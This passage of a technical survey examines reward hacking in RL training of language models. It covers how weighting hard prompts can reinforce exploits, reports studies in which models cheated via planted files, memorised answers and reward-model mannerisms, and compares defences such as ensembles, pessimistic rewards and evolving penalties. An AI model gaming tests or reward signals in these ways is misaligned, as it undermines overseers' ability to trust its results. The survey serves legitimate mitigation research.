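where $N$ is the number of prompts and $\omega$ is the prompt's weight, which is 1 in their version. Whichever response is more common pulls further ahead. The weight changes the speed but not the winner.

Suppose 3 per cent of responses to a hard prompt are exploits, 1 per cent are honest solutions, and the rest are many different failures. By the time 95 per cent of responses pass, honest solutions have fallen from a quarter of the rewarded responses to less than 0.1 per cent. Tripling the prompt's weight gets the policy there in a third of the time. If the starting shares were reversed, the exploits would almost disappear instead, and the same weight would speed up honest learning. With a KL penalty, exploits would still outnumber honest solutions by three to one at the optimum, because the penalised objective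 preserves the starting model's ratio between equally rewarded responses.

### Do models hack more often on harder tasks?

Several studies have measured this in models that had finished training. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had five models play Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle. They planted two opportunities to cheat in files that the models could browse, and a program recorded any use of them. Each game had five levels of difficulty, set by allowing fewer guesses, adding discs or shuffling the tiles more. Each model played each game ten times at every level, for a total of 750 runs. For most models and games, the hacking rate rose steadily with difficulty.

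Each point on the graph of rates covers ten runs of one model on one game, so its standard error can be as large as 16 percentage points. The consistent direction of the results is therefore more informative than any single rate. Some of the rise could come from longer games. Extra discs in the Tower of Hanoi require more moves, which gives a model more time to come across an exploit. Wordle is less open to this objection because its harder levels allow fewer guesses.

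*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reaches a similar result with tool-using agents. It compares standard tasks with harder variants that offer the same exploits but take more work to solve honestly, for instance because they have two to ten times as much data or tighter limits on time and memory. Models that almost never hacked on the standard tasks hacked at measurable rates on the harder ones. Successful honest solutions took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the harder ones.

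Difficulty can also protect against hacking if it makes the exploit harder to carry out. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that every model hacked less often on LeetCode programming problems than on the simpler HumanEval set, and attributes this to hacks being harder to pull off on LeetCode. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) reports a similar effect in training runs that varied how much calculation was needed to use a leaked hint. Harder hints slowed the rise in reward considerably, but every run eventually reached a reward close to 1. The paper hypothesises that models hack when the exploit is easier to find than the solution.

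A hard prompt is therefore risky only if its difficulty hinders honest work more than it hinders cheating. The test-time studies measure a tendency the models acquired in earlier training, and cannot show how reweighting prompts would change it. But a policy that tends to hack on hard prompts will sample more exploits there when training begins, and the extra weight would reinforce those samples.

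### Does harder training data bring hacking on sooner?

The nearest available test of reweighting is in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), which compared unmonitored runs on a hard set of coding problems and an easier set of the same size. The easier set replaced some hard problems with easier ones, which is close to giving hard problems less weight. All ten runs on the hard set ended in hacking, compared with six of ten on the easier set, where hacking began about 70 steps later on average. The difference in the number of runs that hacked could be chance (an exact test gives a $p$-value of about 0.09), but the delay was statistically significant.

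In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) changed the order of the training problems. They collected 325 GRPO runs on coding problems with exploitable tests, and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses were hacks. When training started with the problems that the initial policy solved most often, onset came earlier than under many other orders. They suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until last, when too few honest solutions remain to compete with the exploits.

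This fits the result on easier training sets if easy problems protect the policy only while it trains on them alongside hard ones. However, the two studies are not independent evidence, because both trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on LeetCode problems with the same kind of loophole.

More rollouts per prompt also made hacking start sooner. If a policy finds an exploit once in a thousand attempts, 16 rollouts have a 1.6 per cent chance of including it and 64 have a 6.2 per cent chance. Methods that give hard prompts more rollouts therefore help the policy find rare exploits as well as rare solutions.

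Deng and colleagues built a simulator that predicts when hacking will take over. For each prompt, it tracks the probabilities of a correct response, a hack and any other response, and it estimates how a reward on one prompt changes behaviour on the others. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the onset of hacking in the larger model under eight training methods. The typical prediction was off by 11.3 per cent, compared with 23.5 per cent for an estimate from five real runs of the same training method.

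The simulator also ranks training prompts by how far a hack reinforced on each one spreads to other prompts. In the examples from the three highest-ranked prompts, the model had taken a shortcut or memorised answers instead of solving the problem. These were not simply the most common failures. In one version of the task, programs with memorised answers came to dominate, although they were much rarer at first than incorrect programs that happened to pass the visible tests, which were fairly common. A weight based on how often the policy fails does not distinguish failures that spread from those that don't.

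Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose four new orders for the same problems. In real training, hacking began 96.6 per cent later on average than with four standard orders, and the rate of honest solutions before hacking began was 4.7 per cent higher in relative terms. Those runs changed the order of the prompts but kept their weights the same.

### How one prompt affects hacking on another

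A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it can carry an exploit from one prompt to others, or learn from other prompts to avoid it. Li and colleagues studied this with a network of about 100,000 parameters, small enough for them to calculate the probability of every answer exactly. The network answered 64 multiplication questions. A check accepted the right answer and one planted wrong answer to each question. They varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer, but kept the total number of errors in the check constant.

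Before reinforcement learning, about 13 per cent of rewarded responses were wrong. Training with GRPO and eight responses per question lowered that share by 10 percentage points when each wrong answer was rewarded on only one question, but raised it by 66 points when a single wrong answer was rewarded on all of them. The effect switched from a decrease to an increase when the same wrong answer was rewarded on about 27 per cent of the questions. In a related test with exact gradients, the effect of sharing a wrong answer disappeared when each question had its own copy of the network.

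Training can reinforce or discourage an exploit, depending on its advantage. On a prompt with pass rate $V$, an exploit that passes gets an advantage of $1 - V$ before any rescaling, and one that fails gets $-V$. The table gives these values and the corresponding ones after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, assuming many rollouts.

| Pass rate | Exploit passes | Exploit fails | Exploit passes, GRPO | Exploit fails, GRPO |
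|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.9 | −0.1 | +3.0 | −0.3 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.9 | +0.1 | −0.9 | +0.3 | −3.0 |

Training on hard prompts reinforces a successful exploit more than training on easier prompts does, and it does the least to suppress an exploit that fails. If every response to a prompt fails, all the advantages are zero, so even a perfect check does not discourage the exploit. Most of the suppression comes from prompts that the policy usually solves and whose checks reject the exploit.

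Li and colleagues did not vary the weights on prompts, but their analysis extends easily to weights. Suppose the policy passes 80 per cent of the time on easy prompts and 10 per cent on hard ones, and an exploit works on half the prompts in each group. Suppose also that the exploit is equally likely on every prompt and that learning transfers equally between them. Before rescaling, the average push on the exploit is $0.5 - 0.8 = -0.3$ from easy prompts and $0.5 - 0.1 = +0.4$ from hard ones. If hard prompts have 30 per cent of the weight, the total is −0.09 and training suppresses the exploit. If they have 70 per cent, the total is +0.19 and training amplifies it, even though the prompts and checks are the same.

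This calculation covers only one way that prompts affect each other, and the paper finds that others have effects about as large. The direction of the result also depended on the learning rate. With the Adam optimiser, the two highest learning rates amplified even a wrong answer that worked on a single question. The researchers planted the wrong answers during supervised training, but a language model usually has to discover its exploits.

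### Why choosing low-scoring prompts can still reduce hacking

Shen and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion when they kept only the lowest-scoring tenth of their new prompts as a defence against hacking. In a separate test on their smaller model, training on these prompts matched ordinary PPO for about 2,000 steps, then kept improving until step 4,000 while PPO levelled off. On the larger model, this selection raised the overall score on a demanding test set from 34.0 to 35.1, and early training on mathematics and coding added another 0.3.

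The two conclusions are compatible because a low score means something different before and after training. Shen and colleagues selected low-scoring prompts after an initial PPO run, when the policy had already learned to exploit the reward model on many prompts. Hard prompts that it had hacked would have high scores, so the selection would leave them out and keep those on which a full training run had not found an effective exploit. If a prompt scores low before training, the policy may still learn to exploit the reward model on it.

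In methods that update their weights continually, a group's weight falls when its reward improves, whether the improvement comes from genuine solutions or from an exploit. The lower weight limits further reinforcement on that group, but by then the exploit may have spread to other prompts. Telling genuine improvement from an exploit requires inspecting the rewarded responses, as Shen and colleagues did before they chose their prompts.

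Their results also suggest that reliable scoring mattered more than difficulty. When they restored the mathematics and logic prompts that the selection had removed, performance still improved slightly. They concluded that the harm came from creative writing and role play, where the reward model had no correct answer to compare responses with. Test scores on tasks that a program could check rose throughout training. Scores on other tasks rose until about step 2,800 where the reward model had a correct answer, but only until about step 2,100 where it did not, and then declined.

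Increasing the share of new prompts from 10 per cent to 20 or 50 per cent made the results worse. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that good prompts are scarce. One would also expect worse results if the extra prompts, which had higher scores, were easier to exploit. The test measured overall performance and did not count hacks, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### Groups that look hard because of errors

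Wrong labels and scores can also make a group look hard. Suppose the answer key for a mathematics problem is wrong. Correct solutions fail, so the problem joins the hardest group, and only a response that matches the wrong answer can earn a reward. If one of 16 rollouts matches it, that rollout gets the advantage of 3.9 from the earlier example. Extra weight then trains the policy to repeat the error, and getting better at solving the problem correctly will not lower the weight.

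Researchers encountered this problem with distributionally robust optimisation before anyone applied the method to RLHF. Zhai and colleagues (2021) found in *DORO* that robust training performed poorly and erratically on real data. Its losses fell steadily while average and worst-case accuracy fluctuated. Removing outliers from the data made the same methods accurate and stable, and adding new outliers made them inaccurate and unstable again.

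The examples with the highest losses contain more than their share of errors. If 50 of 1,000 examples have wrong labels and these produce the highest losses, then training on the worst tenth means that half of the examples used are mislabelled, compared with 5 per cent of the full data. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) describes a remedy proposed by Zhai and colleagues, which filters out the examples that fit worst at each update and applies robust training to the rest.

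The filter cannot tell a mislabelled example from a correctly labelled but difficult one. *Contextures* (2025), which recounts the experiment on the criminal-justice dataset COMPAS with groups defined by race and sex, acknowledges that not all the removed examples were true outliers. In RLHF, such a filter could discard the hard prompts that reweighting is meant to help. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* proposes a smoother method that uses gentler weights instead of training on the worst case, but finds that it still tends to overemphasise outliers.

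Named groups offer some protection, because errors spread evenly across them barely change the weights. But errors concentrated in one group, such as a topic with a poor answer key, raise that group's weight for as long as they remain. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) develops a theory that covers both data shifts and corrupted examples. It notes that many earlier attempts to combine the two lacked provable computational guarantees. The paper concerns supervised learning, where corrupted labels stay fixed, whereas a policy trained with RLHF can learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

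There is less evidence from preference data. Shen and colleagues cite a DPO study led by a different researcher named Gao, which found that overly difficult examples hindered alignment. That study removed them before training. This is evidence that extra weight on hard comparisons can harm learning, but it does not show that the extra weight causes reward hacking.

The closest evidence on ambiguity and hacking comes from training with automated rewards. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. They compared clean data with data that included ambiguous cases, and used a much larger model to judge which responses were hacks. The table gives the hacking rates for two reward designs. The first scored only the form of the response and favoured refusals, while the second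 also compared the response with a reference answer.

| Reward | Model size | Clean data | With ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of response only | 2B | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| Form of response only | 4B | 33.2% | 39.3% |
| With reference answer | 2B | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| With reference answer | 4B | 16.6% | 19.9% |

Ambiguous cases raised the hacking rate by 3 to 6 percentage points, while the better reward lowered it by 17 to 19 points on the same data. Yao and colleagues attribute the effect of ambiguity to the reward's design rather than the cases' difficulty, because the reward disagreed with the real objective most often near the boundary between safe and unsafe requests. If they are right, extra weight on such cases would increase hacking even if the model found them no harder than the others.

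### When extra weight should help or harm

Extra weight on hard prompts should help when the policy already solves them honestly more often than it exploits the scorer. The overall hacking rate is a poor guide to which is more common. If 1 per cent of responses to hard prompts are exploits and 0.2 per cent are honest solutions, five in six rewarded responses are exploits even though hacking is rare. Researchers could estimate the ratio of honest solutions to exploits before training by sampling responses to the hard prompts and reading those that earn a reward.

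It also helps if each batch includes prompts that the policy usually solves and whose checks are sound, because training on them discourages exploits on other prompts. Strict worst-group training eventually gives these prompts almost no weight. Limiting the weights, or mixing average and worst-group training, would keep more of that protection.

Extra weight is likely to do harm when exploits outnumber honest solutions or a group's labels are unreliable. Improving the check should come first, and some repairs help much more than others. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. One fixed a wrong answer that worked on every question, and the other fixed wrong answers that each worked on a single question. After training, the first repair left the model 8 percentage points more accurate than the second at one learning rate and 38 points more accurate at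 a higher one. The reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so it did not reveal the difference.

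## Is robustness across prompts enough when the reward model is wrong?

Group reweighting cannot correct a wrong reward model, because it changes how much each prompt counts while the same proxy still scores every response. Suppose answers to easy prompts have an average proxy reward of 3 and an average true reward of 1, while answers to hard prompts average 1 on both. The policy then learns to use a stock phrase that raises the hard group's proxy reward to 3 and lowers its true reward to 0. If the groups are the same size, the results are as follows.

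| Measure | Before the phrase | After the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Average proxy reward | 2 | 3 |
| Worst-group proxy reward | 1 | 3 |
| Gap in proxy reward | 2 | 0 |
| Average true reward | 1 | 0.5 |
| Worst-group true reward | 1 | 0 |

The answers to hard prompts are now worthless, even though training has succeeded by the standards of group DRO and the gap penalty. The gap has closed, and the worst group's proxy reward cannot rise further unless the easy group's rises too. Ordinary RLHF would also push the policy towards the phrase, because the phrase raises the average proxy reward, but group DRO pushes harder because it puts all its weight on the hard group.

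Choosing the weights more carefully would not solve the problem. Let $w_x$ be the weight on prompt $x$ and $\hat r$ the proxy reward. The weighted objective is

$$\sum_x w_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \hat r(x,y).$$

A policy that could treat every prompt separately would maximise the weighted proxy reward by giving the highest-scoring response to each prompt, for any positive weights. If a real improvement raises the hard group's proxy reward to 2 and the phrase raises it to 3, the policy would use the phrase. In practice the weights matter because the policy uses the same parameters for all prompts and training stops before it reaches the maximum.

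### Less pressure on easy prompts

Reweighting can still delay over-optimisation on easy prompts by moving the policy less there. Suppose true reward follows the best-of-$n$ curve of Gao and colleagues, changing by $d(1-\beta d)$ when the policy moves a distance $d$. Suppose also that $\beta$ is 0.5 for the group where the proxy is less reliable and 0.125 for the other, and that training moves the policy a total distance of 4 across the two groups. Equal weights move the policy a distance of 2 on each group, while extra weight on hard prompts moves it 1 on easy prompts and 3 on hard ones.

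| Less reliable proxy on | Distance, easy / hard | Change in true reward, easy / hard | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts | 2 / 2 | 0 / 1.50 | 0.75 |
| Easy prompts | 1 / 3 | 0.50 / 1.88 | 1.19 |
| Hard prompts | 2 / 2 | 1.50 / 0 | 0.75 |
| Hard prompts | 1 / 3 | 0.88 / −1.50 | −0.31 |

Putting extra weight on hard prompts helps when the proxy is worse on easy prompts and does harm when it is worse on hard ones. Even when it helps, the benefit is temporary. If training continues until the distances are 2 and 6, the easy group's gain has fallen back to zero and the hard group's is past its peak.

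Avoiding the decline altogether requires a method that allows for errors in the reward itself. Group DRO maximises the lowest group reward under one reward model. A reward-robust method instead considers a set $\mathcal R$ of reward functions, any of which might be the true one:

$$\max_\pi \min_{r \in \mathcal R}\; J(\pi; r),$$

where $J(\pi; r)$ is the policy's average reward under $r$. The methods below differ mainly in how they choose this set and how cautiously they respond to it.

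### Ensembles of reward models

The simplest set is a handful of reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, train several and combine their scores in one of three ways. Mean optimisation uses the average score. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a penalty for disagreement,

$$\bar r(x,y) - \gamma\,\mathrm{Var}_i\big(r_i(x,y)\big),$$

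where $\bar r$ is the average score, $r_i$ is the score from model $i$ and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The variance here is between reward models scoring the same response, whereas the gap penalty uses the variance between groups.

Suppose three reward models each score an honest answer 1, and score an answer containing the stock phrase 3, 3 and 0 respectively. The second answer's scores have a mean of 2 and a variance of 2, so mean optimisation selects it. Worst-case optimisation selects the honest answer, as does uncertainty weighting if $\gamma$ is above 0.5. But if all three models score the answer with the phrase 3, all three rules select it.

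Coste and colleagues reason that worst-case optimisation prevents over-optimisation as long as at least one reward model does not overestimate the true reward. Their argument also requires the models to share a scale, which training on comparisons does not ensure. If one model scored every response 5 points lower than the others, the worst-case rule would use only that model.

Shared errors are a more serious limitation. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, warn that all the models in an ensemble may make the same mistakes on responses unlike their training data. To test how a single proxy reward model handles such responses, they called a response unsupported if it contained a token that was unexpected at that point given the model's training data. The proxy agreed with a gold model on 75.91 per cent of pairs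 of supported responses but only 58.10 per cent of unsupported pairs, and the share of unsupported responses grew as training went on.

Their own method gives any unsupported token the lowest possible value and leaves the values of other tokens unchanged, so the policy learns to avoid unsupported tokens. This keeps the policy to outputs where the reward model is more accurate, but it doesn't penalise a stock phrase that is common in the training data.

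*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out another drawback of ensembles, which is that they need extra memory and computation even when the models differ only in small added layers. The paper seeks an uncertainty estimate that works with any single trained reward model. Dai and colleagues describe one lightweight method that uses only the last layer's internal representation of a response.

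### Pessimistic reward models

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, keep a single reward model but fine-tune it to stop overrating the responses a policy would exploit. Their method, PET, minimises

$$\big[V_r(\pi_r) - V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big] + \beta\, L_{\text{data}}(r).$$

Here $\pi_r$ is best-of-$n$ sampling with reward model $r$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy, and $V_r$ is a policy's average score under $r$. The last term is the ordinary loss on human comparisons, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

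At each step, the method finds the responses that the current reward model scores highest and lowers their scores relative to those of the reference policy's responses. The loss on human comparisons limits how far they can fall. If people have repeatedly preferred a kind of response, lowering its score makes the reward model predict their choices badly. The loss does not limit the fall for a stock phrase that no comparison supports, or for a good answer unlike anything in the data.

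Training a policy and a reward model against each other is usually unstable. Best-of-$n$ sampling avoids much of the difficulty because its policy follows directly from the reward model, so only the reward model needs training. Once the reward model has been fine-tuned, PPO can maximise its pessimistic reward with no KL penalty.

Xu and colleagues compared the model's summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by people. Best-of-$n$ sampling won 32.0 per cent of these comparisons when it used the ordinary reward model and 39.2 per cent when it used the pessimistic one. PPO on the pessimistic reward performed about as well as DPO and two other recent methods, or better, although its policy moved far from the data. On film reviews, where the true reward was known, this version of PPO scored significantly higher than the alternatives. Moving far from the starting model is therefore not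 harmful in itself if the reward model scores the resulting outputs pessimistically.

Their theoretical guarantee is narrower. Best-of-$n$ sampling with the pessimistic reward performs comparably to best-of-$n$ with any other reward, provided the dataset covers the responses that the other reward would select. Hard prompts may have few good responses in the data, in which case the guarantee offers little.

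### Robustness to every correlated reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a much larger set, containing every reward function whose correlation with the proxy is $\rho$, measured on a reference policy's behaviour. A correlation of 1 would mean trusting the proxy completely. The set places no limit on rewards for behaviour that the reference policy never shows, and exploits are likely to involve such behaviour.

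They solve for the worst reward in this set exactly. After scaling all rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, the objective becomes

$$\rho\, m - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2},$$

where $m$ is the policy's average proxy reward and $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. If the true reward is in the set, this expression is a lower bound on how much the policy improves on the reference.

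For example, suppose half of the reference policy's responses have a proxy reward of 1 and half have −1, and $\rho$ is 0.4. A policy that gives only the responses with a reward of 1, in the same proportions as before, has $m = 1$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, so its true reward improves by at least 0.4. If a policy instead gives only one kind of high-reward response, which made up a sixth of the reference policy's output, its average proxy reward is also 1, but $\chi^2$ is 5 and the bound falls to −1.43. The objective therefore discourages a policy from giving only one kind of response, even when that response has as high a proxy reward as any other.

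The main baseline was ORPO, an earlier method that penalises the whole divergence from the reference policy. In the RLHF test, a 70-million-parameter model supplied the proxy reward and an 8-billion-parameter model supplied the true one.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | −0.29 | 15.97 |
| ORPO | −0.23 | 16.51 |
| Robust to correlated rewards | −0.21 | 16.32 |
| Ensemble | −0.17 | 16.12 |

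Of the three trained policies, the one with the highest proxy reward had the lowest true reward. The ensemble raised the true reward by only 0.15.

The new method improved the worst-case reward from −1.84 under ORPO to −0.10, but its true reward was lower than ORPO's. ORPO had an advantage in that second comparison because its settings came from a search using the true reward, which nobody would have in practice, whereas Liu and colleagues chose their own method's correlation by its worst-case reward. Even so, −0.10 is below the reference policy's reward of zero, so the bound does not guarantee any improvement over that policy.

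Results outside language models were also mixed. In a traffic simulation, the worst-case reward rose from about −19,600 to −268, but the normalised true reward fell from 16.9 to 12.7. In a pandemic simulation, both improved. The method needs an estimate of the correlation. A low estimate makes training too cautious, while a high one makes it rely too much on the proxy. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value.

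### Why penalise regret?

Preparing for the worst reward can make a policy give up useful information in the proxy. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* therefore minimises regret, the difference between the policy's reward and the best reward it could have earned had it known the true reward function. For each prompt, the objective is

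$$\min_\pi \max_{\|r-\hat r\|_1 \le \delta}\Big[\max_y r(y) - \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y)\Big].$$

The condition requires the errors in the proxy's scores, summed over all responses to the prompt, to be at most $\delta$. In the version the paper uses, a limit on Wasserstein distance reduces to this condition.

With the same limit, maximising the worst-case value means maximising the average proxy reward minus $\delta$ times the probability of the most likely response, regardless of that response's score. Regret instead compares the policy with the best response, so lowering that response's score also lowers the standard of comparison. Under regret, the most damaging error is usually to underestimate a high-scoring response that the policy seldom gives.

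Take three responses with proxy rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and let $\delta = 2$. The policies that optimise each objective are as follows.

| Objective | Probabilities | Value if the proxy is right | Worst-case value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 1, 0, 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Worst-case value | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Regret | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 2.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

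The regret policy hedges, but gives the top response more probability than the worst-case policy does. The paper proves that regret optimisation earns at least as much true reward as worst-case optimisation when the proxy ranks the responses correctly. But reward hacking often involves a wrong ranking. If the proxy overrates the top response by 2, that response's true reward is 1, and the worst-case policy earns 1.50 while the regret policy earns 1.25.

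In training, the method is a small change to GRPO that adds a bonus to each response's proxy reward. The bonus is larger when the score is high and the response is improbable. It discourages collapse onto one response, but it could also speed up the discovery of an exploit, since a new exploit is both high-scoring and improbable. The error limit $\delta$ grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, because the reward model is assumed to become less reliable there.

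The experiment trained the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on prompts from Anthropic's preference data. The proxy reward model and a larger gold reward model agreed on 85.7 per cent of pairs. The main results are averages over five seeds. For each method, the table gives the highest gold reward during training, as an improvement over the starting model, and the proxy reward at that point.

| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at peak |
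|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Ensemble, uncertainty-weighted | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Behaviour-supported (Dai and colleagues) | 0.96 | 2.83 |
| *InfoRM* | 0.87 | 2.90 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |
| Regret, bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Regret, shared bonus and changing limit | 1.43 | 2.53 |

Only the last version beat plain PPO and GRPO. The simpler regret method did slightly worse than PPO, so the gain depended on how the bonus was shared and how the limit changed, as well as on the choice of regret. The other defences all peaked lower than PPO, though their own papers report better results. These figures come from one small policy and from a rival team's implementations.

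The method also needs some judgements that are better than the proxy's. The researchers set the initial error limit by comparing the proxy with a stronger reward model on a few prompts, and used a stronger model to tune the other settings. In practice, that comparison would require human labels or a more reliable judge.

### Repairing the reward during training

The methods above decide how to guard against errors without identifying what the errors are. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, instead look for them as training proceeds. Their method, Dynalize, changes the reward to

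$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j \in B_t} h_j(x,y),$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $B_t$ is the current list of penalties. The value of $h_j$ is 1 if a response shows undesirable behaviour $j$ and 0 if it does not. Here $\lambda$ is the size of each penalty, set at 0.5.

Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses, two for each of 16 prompts, with their scores. It looks for undesirable patterns in the responses that training is reinforcing, and can add one new penalty to a list if it finds the same pattern on at least two prompts. A smaller model then checks every response against the list of penalties. A penalty is removed when the policy stops triggering it.

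Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps on clinical counselling and creative writing, where no program can check the answers. They estimated true quality with an external benchmark for each task.

| Task | Training reward | Peak benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Late reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
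| Counselling | With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Writing | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Writing | With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Training on the reward model alone gave a higher reward-model score but a lower benchmark score than training with the penalties, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. The final benchmark score with the penalties was higher than the best score without them, so stopping ordinary training early would not have closed the gap. The benchmark score still declined with the penalties, but by less than half as much.

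The habits were easy to recognise once someone looked for them. When the policy was trained without penalties, about 60 per cent of its counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Over 90 per cent of the counselling replies showed at least one of the habits Dynalize had found, and the average was more than four per reply. With penalties, the average was below two.

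Half of the late improvement in counselling came from one of the benchmark's five categories, the quality of AI-specific communication, which rose from 2.52 to 3.66. The other four each rose by 0.19 to 0.35. Removing mannerisms therefore seems to have improved the style of the replies more than their clinical content.

A fixed penalty may also be too small. In the opening example, the stock phrase raises the proxy reward from 1 to 3. Subtracting 0.5 leaves 2.5, which is still above 1, so the policy would keep using the phrase. When Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the discovered habits, they found that the policy still hacked it, and that adding evolving penalties to the retrained model improved performance.

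### Combining robustness over prompts and rewards

None of these experiments compares group weights with a reward-robust method on the same benchmark. The regret experiment tested nine methods, but none weights groups of prompts. Zheng and colleagues did not test the gap penalty against ensembles or pessimistic rewards. A direct comparison would require training four policies (one with group weights, one with a robust reward, one with both and one with neither) and reporting gold reward separately for easy and hard prompts.

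Mandal and colleagues came closest to a combination by applying distance-based robustness both to fitting the reward model and to training the policy. Both parts protect against changes in the data, but neither covers a range of possible rewards. The regret method's algorithm allows for errors on each prompt separately and then averages over prompts. Part of the theory behind this method goes further and limits only the average error across prompts, so errors can concentrate wherever the policy is most exposed. The experiments did not test a version of the algorithm built on that limit.

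One could combine the two kinds of robustness by maximising the lowest reward over both groups and reward functions:

$$\max_\pi \min_g \min_{r \in \mathcal R}\; J_g(\pi; r).$$

In the opening example, suppose a second reward model gives the correct rewards. The lowest score falls from 1 to 0 when the phrase appears, so the combined objective discourages it. If both models overrate the phrase, the objective still favours it.

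Group weights and pessimism can also interact badly. Suppose two groups both have an average score of 1, but the scores from an ensemble of reward models are identical in the first group and have a variance of 0.8 in the second. With $\gamma = 1$, the uncertainty-weighted scores are 1 and 0.2. Group DRO then moves weight to the second group, so the policy trains hardest where the reward models' scores differ most. This is useful if the policy can find responses that the models score similarly, but if their scores differ on every response, the second group keeps the extra weight without any benefit.

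Groups could be more useful for finding errors in the reward. Dynalize samples 16 prompts at a time and can detect a habit only if it appears in responses to at least two of them. If an exploit works only on a topic that makes up 2 per cent of prompts, a random sample includes at least two of those prompts about 4 per cent of the time, or once in 125 training steps on average. Sampling some responses from every topic would find such an exploit sooner, without giving the topic extra weight in training.
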